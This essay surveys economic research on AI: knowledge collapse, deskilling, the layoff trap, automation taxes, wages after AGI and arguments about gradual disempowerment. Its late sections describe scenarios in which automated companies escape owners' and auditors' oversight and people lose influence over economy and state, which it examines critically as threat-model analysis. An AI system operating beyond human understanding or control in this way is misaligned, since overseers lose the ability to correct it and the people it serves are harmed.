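The research cannot show whether anyone is losing the ability to think for themselves. The researchers studied each conversation in isolation, so they could not follow a person over months or compare them with someone who did not use AI. The research also provides little evidence about gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy and the state, which could happen even if every conversation went well.

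### When everyone learns a little less

A person who lets AI do the learning may also make other people worse off. When a programmer works out why a program crashes and posts the answer online, thousands of others can use it. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this effect on others. In the model, AI gives each person good advice but still destroys their shared knowledge.

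In the model, a good decision requires general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Effort at learning produces both. AI supplies only knowledge of the particular case. Four quantities drive the result:

- *X* is the stock of general knowledge that people share.
- *e* is the effort each person puts into learning.
- *τ* is the accuracy of AI's advice.
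- *I* is the number of people who pool what they learn.

General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, at a rate the model calls Σ². If *λ* is the amount of general knowledge that a unit of effort produces, the next generation inherits

*X*(next) = 1 ÷ [Σ² + 1 ÷ (*X* + *λIe*)].

Suppose *X* is 10 and Σ² is 0.02. If nobody makes any effort, the next generation inherits only 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.1) = 8.3. To pass on the full 10, people must add 2.5 through their own learning.

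People decide how much effort to put into learning based on what they personally gain, without considering how their learning affects others. They gain more when general knowledge (*X*) is high, because they need it to make use of particular facts. They gain less when AI accuracy (*τ*) is high, because AI already supplies most of those facts. More accurate AI therefore reduces effort, which lowers *X*, which reduces effort further.

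In the model, this spiral ends in collapse only if a 1 per cent cut in the reward for effort reduces effort by more than about 4 per cent (an elasticity above 4). Suppose the stock of knowledge is already small and falls to a quarter of that level. The reward for effort then halves, while the effort needed to maintain the stock falls to a sixteenth. Knowledge recovers if halving the reward cuts effort to a quarter, but dwindles to nothing if it cuts effort to a thirty-second.

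Above that line, the outcome depends on how accurate AI is. Up to a certain accuracy, a society keeps most of its general knowledge if it starts with enough, and loses all of it otherwise. Beyond that accuracy, every society ends up with none. Below the line, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge, but never to zero.

Nobody has measured this elasticity, an objection raised in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026). A value of 4 would be high compared with most estimates of how working hours respond to pay, which are below 1. Learning could be more responsive than working hours, because people can often skip it without anyone noticing.

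Other assumptions also make collapse more likely in the model. In the model, AI's advice is worthless to people without general knowledge, but in reality a patient can benefit from the right dose of a drug without knowing how it works. The basic version also has AI discovering no general knowledge itself. When Acemoglu and colleagues allow it to, knowledge falls to a low level but not to zero. AI also stays equally accurate as human knowledge disappears, although the researchers say AI depends on that knowledge. If AI's advice got worse, people would have a reason to start learning again.

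The model also leaves out teachers. Robbins points out in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that everyone in the model lives for one period and makes the same choice. Real generations overlap, and some older people pass on what they know even if it earns them nothing. Universities and professional exams also make people learn more than they would choose to. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that such requirements make effort less elastic, which makes collapse less likely.

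Some evidence supports the first step of the argument. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by about 25 per cent within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites where ChatGPT was less available or less useful. Experienced users cut back as much as beginners, so the missing posts were not just easy questions. This shows that people share less in public, which could happen without their knowing any less.

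In the model, a government can prevent collapse by banning agentic AI until knowledge recovers and then permanently limiting AI's accuracy. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, also recommends this policy in its summary. It would be hard to persuade voters that their medical advice should be deliberately worse, especially based on a number nobody has measured. Pooling human knowledge more effectively helps in every version of the model and harms nobody. But when the groups that share knowledge are already large, expanding them from 1,000 people to a million only about doubles the AI accuracy that a society can tolerate.

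### Making people practise

Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand briefly in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was too risky. Similarly, US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days, in an aircraft or an approved simulator. Since 2019, airlines have also had to train pilots in simulators to recover by hand from a full stall and to fly without reliable speed readings, the two problems that the crew of flight 447 failed to handle.

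Tests of pilots support this emphasis on recent practice. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots land by hand in a simulator, using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few landings a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. How recently the pilots had practised mattered more than their total flying hours.

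People also need to practise the right skill. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). Most could still handle the controls well, even if they seldom flew by hand. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a moving map, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. People now give AI mostly mental work of this kind, so an accountant, for example, would benefit more from looking for errors in a set of accounts than from typing one out by hand.

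Software can also prompt people to think while they use AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people hand less of their thinking to an AI assistant when it gives them feedback on how they are using it. Such feedback is much cheaper than a simulator, but users can ignore it, and the finding is about effort rather than skill.

Employers who want their staff to practise without AI may have to supervise them. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers made the instructions stricter for the second pilot, and about 25 per cent still used it.

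## Can firms that automate destroy the demand they live on?

A firm that lets its skills decay mostly harms itself and its staff, but a firm that dismisses its staff can also harm other firms, because workers spend their wages at those firms. If enough firms replace people with AI, each may cut its costs but end up with customers who have too little money. Economists have described two ways this could happen. Workers could have too little to spend, or they could have too little to save, which would leave the economy short of investment.

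### The layoff trap

Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas set out the spending version in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026). They imagine an industry of *N* identical firms. Each has the same number of tasks, and at first people do all of them. Each firm then chooses what share of its tasks, *α*, to give to AI. Its choice depends on five other quantities:

- *w* is the wage the firm pays for one task.
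- *c* is what AI costs for the same task, so the firm saves *s* = *w* − *c*.
- *η* (eta) is the share of their lost wages that displaced workers get back, whether from new jobs, benefits or anything else.
- *λ* (lambda) is the share of their income that workers spend on the industry's products.
- *k* is friction, meaning how quickly automation becomes more expensive as the firm moves on to tasks that are harder to hand over.

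When AI takes over one task, workers lose (1 − *η*)*w* of income, and the industry loses sales worth

*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*.

The firms share the industry's sales equally, so the firm that dismissed the worker loses only *ℓ*/*N*, and its rivals lose the rest. If the firm automates a share *α* of its tasks, its own decision changes its profit per task by

*α*(*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) − *kα*²/2.

Its rivals' automation also costs it sales, but it has no control over that. Automating slightly more brings in *s* − *ℓ*/*N* and costs *kα*, so the firm stops where the two are equal:

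*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*.

If the owners of all the firms decided together, they would count every lost sale and stop at

*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

Suppose the wage is 1, workers spend half their income on the industry's products and displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their lost wages. Each automated task then costs the industry 0.35 in sales (0.5 × 0.7). With ten firms and a friction of 1, the results for two prices of AI are:

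| Cost of AI per task | Share firms automate | Best share for the owners together | Actual change in profit per task | Change at the best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 66.5% | 35% | +0.012 | +0.061 |
| 0.4 | 56.5% | 25% | −0.018 | +0.031 |

At a cost of 0.3, competition takes away most of what the owners could have gained, but they still end up slightly richer than they were without AI. At a cost of 0.4, they end up poorer. The formulas imply that owners lose whenever *s* is less than *ℓ*(2 − 1/*N*), which in this example means when AI costs more than 0.335, up to the price at which firms stop buying it. More expensive AI is therefore more dangerous to the owners than cheap AI, because each dismissal loses them the same sales but saves them less. Even after counting the 30 per cent they recover, workers' income falls by 47 per cent when AI costs 0.3 and by 40 per cent when it costs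 0.4.

More competition makes the problem worse. A single firm would bear all the lost sales, so it would automate the right amount for its owners. With two firms, automation is 17.5 percentage points too high, and with ten it is 31.5 points too high. A cheaper AI leaves this gap unchanged, as the table shows, but an AI that produces more per task widens it because each firm hopes to take customers from its rivals, though none gains any when they all try.

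A manager who understood all this would still automate, because a firm that holds back alone still loses sales when its rivals' layoffs reduce demand, and it saves no wages. The model therefore meets the hardest condition of a trap, that foresight alone does not stop adoption. It is weaker on exit cost, because it covers only one period and so cannot show automation becoming harder to reverse over time. Falk and Tsoukalas say that investments in AI are largely irreversible, but they assume this rather than derive it from the model.

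### A tax or a basic income?

Falk and Tsoukalas want the government to charge firms for each task they automate. The charge would equal the sales that the firm's rivals lose as a result, *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*), or 0.315 in the example. When AI costs 0.4, a firm saves 0.6 per task, pays 0.315 in tax and loses 0.035 of its own sales. That leaves 0.25, so it automates 25 per cent of its tasks, which is the best share for the owners as a group. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed charging people for the harm their decisions do to others.

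The owners gain only if they get the tax revenue back. If the government returns it to the firms in equal payments, each firm ends up 0.031 ahead. If the revenue never returns to the industry, the owners end up almost 0.05 below where they started, which is worse than having no tax. Falk and Tsoukalas think it more natural to give the money to displaced workers. Some of it would then return to the firms as sales, and retraining might also raise *η*. But the owners would have less reason to support the tax, even though the argument for it is that it benefits them too.

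Many better-known policies do not change how much a firm automates in this model. A 25% tax on all profit leaves the most profitable amount of automation unchanged. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with or without a job, raises every firm's sales by a fixed amount. But dismissing one more worker still saves the firm the same sum and removes the same wage from the economy, so firms automate just as much.

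The firms could not easily solve the problem by agreement either. When AI costs 0.4, five of the ten firms acting in their joint interest would automate 42.5 per cent of their tasks. That is less than the 56.5 per cent they would automate if each acted alone, but still well above 25 per cent. Each of the five would also gain by quitting the agreement, and rivals cannot easily see how much of a firm's work AI does.

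Scott Santens, who campaigns for basic income, objects that Falk and Tsoukalas get their result by defining a basic income as a fixed sum that changes nobody's behaviour. He thinks a secure income would help people retrain, start businesses or wait for a better job, all of which raise *η*. If a basic income raised *η* from 0.3 to 0.5, the excess automation in the example would fall from 31.5 points to 22.5. He adds that a secure income might lead people to pay more for things made by other people, which the model leaves out by making human and AI work identical.

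His argument about *η* is logically sound, and Falk and Tsoukalas warn that their result is not a judgment on every kind of basic income. But whether such payments raise *η* is an empirical question. Santens cites research by Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu on Alaska, which has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982. They found no effect on overall employment and some increase in part-time work, which suggests that small payments do not make people stop working. However, the dividend is usually only $1,000 to $2,000 a year, and the finding does not show that it helps people who lose a job recover more of their wages.

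Santens also disagrees about the purpose of a tax. He regards most automation as good and blames the harm on the rule that people need a job to have an income. He would use a tax to pay for the basic income, not to slow automation. A charge on each automated task would slow automation however the government spent the money, so his other proposals fit his aim better. One would tax land, and another would make public companies issue about 1.5 per cent of new shares each year to a national fund that pays everyone a dividend.

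An automation tax would also be hard to collect. A tax office could look at payrolls and purchases to see which tasks a firm had handed to AI, but a new firm that had never employed anyone would have no earlier staff for comparison. Work might also move to countries without the tax. And if displaced workers found better-paid jobs, the right policy would be to subsidize automation instead.

### When workers can no longer save

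In the other version of the trap, the economy runs short of investment. *Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) simulates an economy in which people live for two periods, working when young and living on their savings when old. Some workers write software, and the rest do jobs that depend on empathy and dealing with people. In the model, the code that programmers write reduces demand for their labour later, because an economy with a large stock of lasting code needs fewer people to write more.

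Lower wages leave young people with less to save. Their savings pay for the next generation's machines and buildings, so the next generation produces, earns and saves less. Benzell and colleagues find that under certain conditions this leaves everyone worse off in the long run, although the technology made the economy more productive at first.

A simpler example with invented numbers shows the same pattern. Suppose an economy's income is ten times the square root of its capital. It starts with capital of 9, so its income is 30. The young receive 60 per cent of that, or 18. They save half, which gives the next generation capital of 9, so the economy stays the same size.

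Now suppose AI makes everything 20 per cent more productive but cuts the workers' share of income from 60 per cent to 30 per cent:

| | Capital | Income | Wages | Saved for the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 9 | 30 | 18 | 9 |
| First generation with AI | 9 | 36 | 10.8 | 5.4 |
| Second generation | 5.4 | 27.9 | 8.4 | 4.2 |
| Third generation | 4.2 | 24.5 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| Long run | 3.2 | 21.6 | 6.5 | 3.2 |

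The first generation's income rises by a fifth, but the second generation is already poorer than people were before AI. People who are already old when AI arrives do best, because they own the capital and take a larger share of a larger income. In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Kotlikoff likewise argues that new code enriches people living now by impoverishing those who come later.

The harm in this example comes from how income is shared between young and old, so the government can prevent it. In the first generation with AI, old people receive 25.2. If the government gives 7.2 of that to the young, the young again have 18 and save 9, and income stays at 36. The old keep 18, which is 50% more than the 12 they had before AI. Benzell and colleagues also find that carefully designed redistribution can prevent the decline, while blunter measures, such as weakening copyright on software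 or restricting how much people work, can make it worse.

A bigger improvement in technology can also solve the problem. In the example, the long-run loss disappears if AI raises productivity by more than about 41 per cent, rather than the 20 per cent assumed. *Robots: Curse or Blessing?* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) finds something similar in a related model, where in some simulations small advances in robots make later generations poorer and large ones make them richer. Harm is more likely when people save little and when products that robots can make are close substitutes for those they cannot. *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda) shows that even in an economy with a single product, better robots can reduce total output after a generation, because they lower the wages of the workers who compete with them.

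### Do owners spend too little or too much?

The two models make almost opposite assumptions about the people who own the machines. In the layoff trap, little of the money that firms save on wages returns to the industry as sales. In *Robots Are Us*, old people spend what they own and leave too little invested. Encouraging owners to spend more would help in the layoff trap but do damage in *Robots Are Us*.

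Falk and Tsoukalas do consider owners who spend. If owners spent half their profits on the industry's products, firms in the example with AI at 0.4 would automate 53.6 per cent of their tasks instead of 56.5 per cent. The drop is small because a firm that automates still shares the lost sales with nine others.

The economist Albrecht (2026) raises a broader objection in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*. He was answering a scenario from Citrini Research, an investment research firm, in which AI pushes unemployment to 10 per cent by 2028. He points out that all output is somebody's income. If workers receive a smaller share, the owners receive a larger one, which they either spend or save. Their savings can pay for investment, such as the hundreds of billions of dollars that technology companies are spending on data centres.

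The layoff trap model counts the wages a firm stops paying but leaves out what the AI supplier does with the money it receives. Falk and Tsoukalas say that looking at one industry understates the danger, because layoffs in other industries would also reduce that industry's sales. But AI suppliers, builders and electricity companies would also have more income, and some of their employees would buy the industry's products.

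But Albrecht's accounting does not rule out a slump, because spending and income are also equal in a recession, when both fall together. If households spend less and companies do not invest more, the economy produces less until income has fallen to match spending. The type of spending matters too, since a restaurant near a closed office gains little from a data centre in another state.

An investment boom would weaken the mechanism of *Robots Are Us* in a similar way. In the simplified example, owners could keep income at 36 forever by saving a seventh of what they receive. Many rich people save far more than that and leave much of their wealth to their children. Benzell himself writes on his Stanford Digital Economy Lab page that if AI and robots could do anything, national savings policy would be the most important policy for growth.

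### Falling prices and new work

Albrecht also criticizes Citrini for leaving out prices. When AI makes a service cheaper to provide, competition lowers its price, and customers can buy more of it or spend the savings on something else.

Prices do fall in the layoff trap, which makes its losses harder to interpret. In the basic version, AI does each task exactly as well as a worker did, so the industry makes as many goods as before. Customers have less money, so the price falls until the firms have sold everything. When AI costs 0.4, sales revenue falls by almost 0.2 per task. The firms lose that money, but people who still have their incomes pay less for the same goods. Total consumption of the industry's products stays the same but shifts from displaced workers to everyone else.

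Falk and Tsoukalas measure profits and wages in money, and they acknowledge that this understates what consumers gain when AI makes more goods per task. Their model can therefore show that firms and their workers lose income together, but not that society as a whole becomes poorer. Falling prices can also do harm, because a displaced worker's mortgage payments do not fall with them.

Whether the trap exists at all depends on *η*, the share of lost wages that workers get back. With AI at 0.4 and everything else in the example unchanged:

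| Share of lost wages recovered | Share firms automate | Best share for the owners together | Change in profit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56.5% | 25% | −0.018 |
| 75% | 58.8% | 47.5% | +0.106 |
| 100% | 60% | 60% | +0.180 |
| 120% | 61% | 70% | +0.241 |

If workers move to jobs that pay 20 per cent more, firms automate too slowly, because each firm ignores the extra sales its rivals would gain. The owners end up worse off than before AI only if workers recover less than about 37 per cent of their lost wages. Even if workers spent all their income on the industry's products, that threshold would rise only to 68 per cent.

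Past layoffs were usually less damaging than that. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993) that, years later, experienced workers who had left struggling firms in Pennsylvania still earned about 25 per cent less. That is a severe loss for the workers, but if they recovered 75 per cent of their earnings, the owners in the example would still be well ahead, even though they would automate more than is best for them. Workers might recover less if AI displaced people in many occupations at once, because they would compete for the remaining jobs.

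People disagree about how much new work AI will create. Albrecht argues that people will keep a comparative advantage in the work where they are least far behind AI. Suppose AI is 100 times as productive as a person at coding and ten times as productive at caring for patients. In the time AI takes to do an hour's worth of human care, it could do ten hours' worth of human coding. A person who provides that care gives up only one hour of coding, so it makes sense for people to do the caring even though AI is better at both. This shows that people would have work to do, but not how much they would be paid, and pay matters most if AI comes to do nearly everything.

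Albrecht also gives the example of cash machines. They made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers than before. The new jobs lasted for decades, but the number of American tellers has since fallen sharply as customers moved to banking on their phones.

*Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, goes further and rejects the idea that only technology that creates new tasks is clearly good for workers. It argues that, by that standard, farmers should have had better tools for planting seeds by hand instead of tractors. Tractors did make food cheaper and free people for other work. The argument is good over several generations, but higher wages came too late for many handloom weavers, and a firm loses sales as soon as its customers lose their wages.

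Kotlikoff is sceptical about new work because few people can invent new products or tasks, and AI is already better than people at developing some kinds of product. *Building pro-worker AI* (2026) takes a middle position, accepting that AI could displace many workers but arguing that it can also help people learn new skills and take on tasks they could not do before. If so, *η* depends partly on the kind of AI that developers build. But in the layoff trap, no single firm has a reason to pay extra for the kind that keeps its rivals' customers employed.

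### What central banks and governments can do

The layoff trap model leaves out central banks, which exist partly to prevent shortages of spending. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) includes one. In its model, AI raises the amount the economy could produce but reduces workers' share of income. Because workers spend more of each extra dollar than owners do, total spending can fall and cause a slump. If the central bank cuts interest rates enough, other spending replaces the missing demand and the economy booms instead.

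Fornaro and Wolf find two limits to this remedy. At first, AI makes it harder for a central bank to keep both inflation and unemployment low. Later, weak demand may require interest rates below zero. Central banks can hardly set rates that low, because people can hold cash instead of paying a bank to keep their money.

*Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* (Brault, Haghighi and Yang, 2026) models an economy with two sectors and wages that employers cannot easily cut. In this model, firms need fewer workers in the short run even when AI only makes people more productive at their existing tasks, and unemployment rises unless the central bank responds. But interest rates affect the whole economy at once, so cutting them to help dismissed office workers also makes borrowing cheaper for builders who may already have more orders than they can fill.

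Governments can send money directly to people who have lost their wages. Unlike a universal basic income, payments that depend on losing a job raise *η* in the layoff trap and reduce the excess automation. Unemployment insurance already does this, but in most American states it lasts no more than 26 weeks and typically replaces less than half the lost wage. That may be enough for someone between two similar jobs, but a person whose occupation is disappearing would need support for longer.

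### Are displaced wages coming back?

By late 2026, there was evidence that AI was hurting some young workers, but not that it had reduced demand across the economy. In August, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab published an update of "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", a study of American employment. The update reported no widespread displacement, but found that the employment gap between young workers exposed to AI and their peers had widened to 19 per cent.

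An earlier version had put the relative fall since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 at 16 per cent for people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, according to Fortune (2026). Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, is quoted by Fortune as pointing out that the same researchers found more entry-level jobs where AI helps people instead of replacing them. The firm has an interest in a reassuring answer, but according to the Stanford headline, too, displacement is not widespread. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, reported in April that the American labour market "largely reflects stability".

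A 19 per cent gap among young workers is too small to cause a general shortage of customers. Suppose this group makes up 2 per cent of all employees. Even if the entire gap consisted of people with no job, it would amount to less than 0.4 per cent of employment, and a smaller share of wages because young workers earn less than average. A general shortage would become a danger if the gap spread to older workers, who earn more and support more people.

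The gap also doesn't reveal *η*. A graduate who fails to get a programming job may be unemployed, or may be working as a teacher for nearly the same pay. In both cases the programming job is missing from the employment figures, but the effect on spending is very different.

Demand can keep growing for a time while workers receive a smaller share of income. In the third quarter of 2025, workers' share of the output of American businesses outside farming fell to about 54 per cent, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began the series in 1947. Consumer spending and company profits still grew that quarter. The share has been falling since about 2000, so AI cannot be the main cause, and the figures predate the more capable AI agents of 2026.

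Falk and Tsoukalas propose a more direct test, which is to look for an industry where profits fall as firms lay off large numbers of people. Cost-cutting technology normally raises profits, so such a fall would be the sign of a layoff trap. They suggest checking customer support, software services and the back offices of banks, where many competing firms are adopting AI at the same time. They acknowledge that too few workers have been displaced so far for the effect to be visible.

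To test whether firms that automate destroy the demand they live on, researchers would need to follow dismissed workers for several years and record their earnings, benefits and spending. They would also have to compare firms that have many of those workers as customers with firms that have few. Falling profits alone would not prove the claim, because profits also fall when firms compete harder, which benefits their customers.

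## Would an economy that no longer needs people's work still serve them?

Dismissed workers can recover their wages only if employers still want something that people can do. Economists have modelled economies with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything a person can. In their models the economy becomes far richer than today's, and people can still earn something by working. But wages shrink to a tiny share of income, and firms and governments could manage without anybody's labour. Whether people then live well depends on who owns the machines and whether those who run the state have a reason to look after everyone else.

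### When automation raises wages and when it lowers them

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, treat all work as a collection of small tasks, ranked by how much computing a machine needs to do them. People can do every task. Machines can do all those below a certain computing requirement, and that limit rises over time. Doing more of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another.

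Automation has two opposite effects on wages in this model. It raises output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also crowds the same number of workers into fewer tasks. Suppose machines can do a share *a* of the tasks and there are *K* machines per worker, each as productive as a person. For one strength of complementarity, the model gives

output per worker = 1 ÷ [*a*²/*K* + (1 − *a*)²]

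wage = [output per worker × (1 − *a*)]².

With nine machines per worker, and with everything measured against what a person produces without machines, the results are:

| Tasks that machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% |
| 80% | 9 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% or more | 10 | 1 | 10% |

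Wages more than quadruple and then fall back to where they began, although output never falls. The formulas hold only until machines can do 90 per cent of tasks. Beyond that, so few tasks need a person that some workers must do the same jobs as machines, and a worker earns exactly what a machine earns.

Adding machines can restore wages, but only while some tasks still need people. With 99 machines per worker and 90 per cent of tasks automated, the wage is 30. If machines can also do the remaining 10 per cent, the wage falls to 1 and stays there however many machines the economy adds.

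Korinek and Suh simulate four futures. In the first, there is no limit to how difficult tasks can be, so some always remain for people, and wages keep rising at about the pace of the past century. In two others, full automation arrives within 20 years or within five, the range the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. Output then grows about ten times faster, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In the fourth, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse, then recover once the economy has built enough machines to make workers scarce again.

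The dates are assumptions, not forecasts. Workers' prospects depend on whether the tasks that only people can do eventually run out. Korinek and Suh think they might, because the computing power of the human brain is finite. But people could choose to keep some jobs for themselves, such as those of priests and judges. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines were able to do everything. Slowing automation would also help workers, but it would mean giving up a growing share of output.

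### The price of a replacement

Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, works out in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) what would determine wages after AGI. He separates bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. Producing energy and moving goods are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts are probably supplementary. He shows that if computing power keeps growing, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people.

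No employer will then pay a worker more than the cost of the computing power that could replace them. If an hour of a nurse's work would take 50 units of computing at $2 each, a hospital will pay the nurse at most $100 an hour. In the model, the price of computing eventually settles at a constant level, so the nurse's pay stops growing however rich the economy becomes. People in supplementary jobs earn less than the cost of the computing that could replace them, because otherwise someone would automate their jobs too.

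Restrepo cites estimates that matching one human brain takes at least 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹. On those figures, eight billion people have about 80,000 times the computers' capacity. If AGI existed and computing power doubled every year, computers would match people's combined capacity in about 16 years. About seven years later, wages could be at most 1 per cent of all income.

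More encouragingly, Restrepo finds that total wages would never fall below their level before AGI. If some workers set up a zone without AGI and produced things the old way, they could earn their old wages there, so the rest of the economy must be paying workers at least that much on average. Consistent with this result, the wage in the table above falls from its peak of about 4.3 but never below 1, the wage in an economy without machines.

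That floor may be far below today's wages, because Restrepo starts from an economy in which computers do no work at all, whereas today's workers already benefit from machines. The guarantee also covers workers only as a group, so some could lose a great deal. And a zone without AGI would have to outbid the AI economy for land and energy. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails in that case, but replies that the total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still not fall. People who own no land or other scarce resources could still be worse off. Korinek and Suh find that shortages of fixed resources such as minerals can cause both stagnation and a collapse in wages.

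The effect on workers also depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other jobs. If firms have plenty of computing power and are waiting only for better AI, wages move in jumps. Workers whose jobs AI cannot yet do may earn a large wage premium, then lose it suddenly when AI can do their last remaining task.

Other economists doubt that human work would lose its importance so completely. Moravec's paradox is that some tasks that are easy for people, such as moving around a cluttered room, are hard for machines. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if essential physical work takes enough computing power to automate, people may keep doing it for a long time and keep a real share of income. They would keep that share forever only if computing power stopped growing or machines could never do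 the work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the true limit on growth is the cost of having people verify what AI produces. That could make good checkers valuable, provided enough people still have the skills.

In these models, full automation with 99 machines per worker gives an output of 100 per worker and a wage of 1. People who own no capital would have only that wage, but a 10 per cent tax on the machines' earnings would raise 9.9 per worker, almost ten times as much. Such an economy could easily support everyone, but the models leave out the possibility that a government might choose not to do so.

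### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think that governments might well choose not to. They argue that people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system rebelling. This would be a trap for humanity as a whole. The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures now give people much of what they want, though far from perfectly.
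2. People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy. But institutions also serve people because they need their labour, taxes and consent.
3. AI can take over the work that people do for these institutions, so the institutions stop needing them. Votes and purchases also carry less weight.
4. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
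5. Drift in one institution spreads to the others.
6. If they all drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence events, and they cannot get that power back.

The economy depends on people as both workers and customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American output, and most households pay for it out of wages. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and police officers, and the soldiers and police can refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt. Cultures also depend on people, so a belief that ruins the communities that hold it usually dies out with them. AI systems could keep spreading such a belief after those communities are gone.

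Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while AI systems make most of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford food and shelter because AI-run firms outbid them for land and energy. The wage models show how relative disempowerment could happen. Absolute disempowerment would also require governments to fail to redistribute even a little of an enormous income.

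States regulate markets and voters can replace governments, but Kulveit and colleagues think that using one of the three systems to correct another can simply move the problem. A universal basic income, for example, would replace lost wages, but people who once paid for the state would then depend on it for their living. This would give the state more leverage over them at a time when it needed them less.

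The last step, the claim that people could never recover their influence, is the least secure. It rests mainly on the claims that automated police and armies could stop any revolt and that countries that limit AI would fall behind those that do not. Neither shows that the loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Handing decisions to AI is not enough to meet that definition, because people may keep the right to overrule it, the means to replace it and institutions that can change the arrangement.

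### Companies with no human customers

A story in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) shows how an economy could drift in this way. Software that advises managers becomes so good that managers let it run their staff. Companies that keep people in charge cannot match their rivals' prices, and nearly all of them automate or fail. At first, goods become cheap, dismissed workers receive generous payments and living standards rise in almost every country.

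The automated companies can deal with one another faster than with people. Eventually a group of them in mining, construction, power, freight and manufacturing can supply everything its members need. Critch and Russell call this group a production web. It still sells cheap goods to people, but it no longer needs their money or their work. It gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen. By the time people agree that it is harmful, they depend on it for their basic needs, so shutting it down could mean decades of hardship and perhaps famine.

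A company that sells only to other companies can still serve people. A steelmaker may never sell to a household, but its profits go to shareholders, who spend them on things they want. The web stops serving people only if its owners can no longer collect the profits or replace the management. In the story, this happens because boards cannot follow what the software is doing and auditors find no records that a person could read. Courts would also have to fail, since they could otherwise order a company to pay its owners or stop polluting. Critch and Russell present the story as a possibility and do not estimate how likely it is. Their real example of harm that no single firm caused is the 2010 flash crash, and people were able to reverse that damage.

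The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a less orderly path in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden AI takeover, with an accumulative one. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as manipulation, insecure computer systems and economic disruption slowly weaken a society until a shock brings it down, perhaps one that a healthier society would have survived. Her hypothesis is easier to check than the production web because it implies that societies should take longer to recover from ordinary cyberattacks or financial crises as they rely more on AI.

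### Do oil states neglect their people?

No state has yet been able to do without human labour, but some live largely from oil. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that AGI could affect other countries the way oil has affected many of these. Rulers who get their money from oil have little reason to educate people or listen to them, and the same would be true if the money came from data centres. Kulveit makes the same comparison in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest*, saying that oil states tend to be authoritarian because they do not rely on most citizens' taxes.

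The political scientist Michael Ross found support for this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), which compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. He suggested that governments used oil money to keep taxes low, buy support and pay for security forces.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that such comparisons can mislead. Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, and an oil state might have been a dictatorship without it. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and found no sign that growing reliance on oil and minerals made a country less democratic. If anything, it made countries more democratic.

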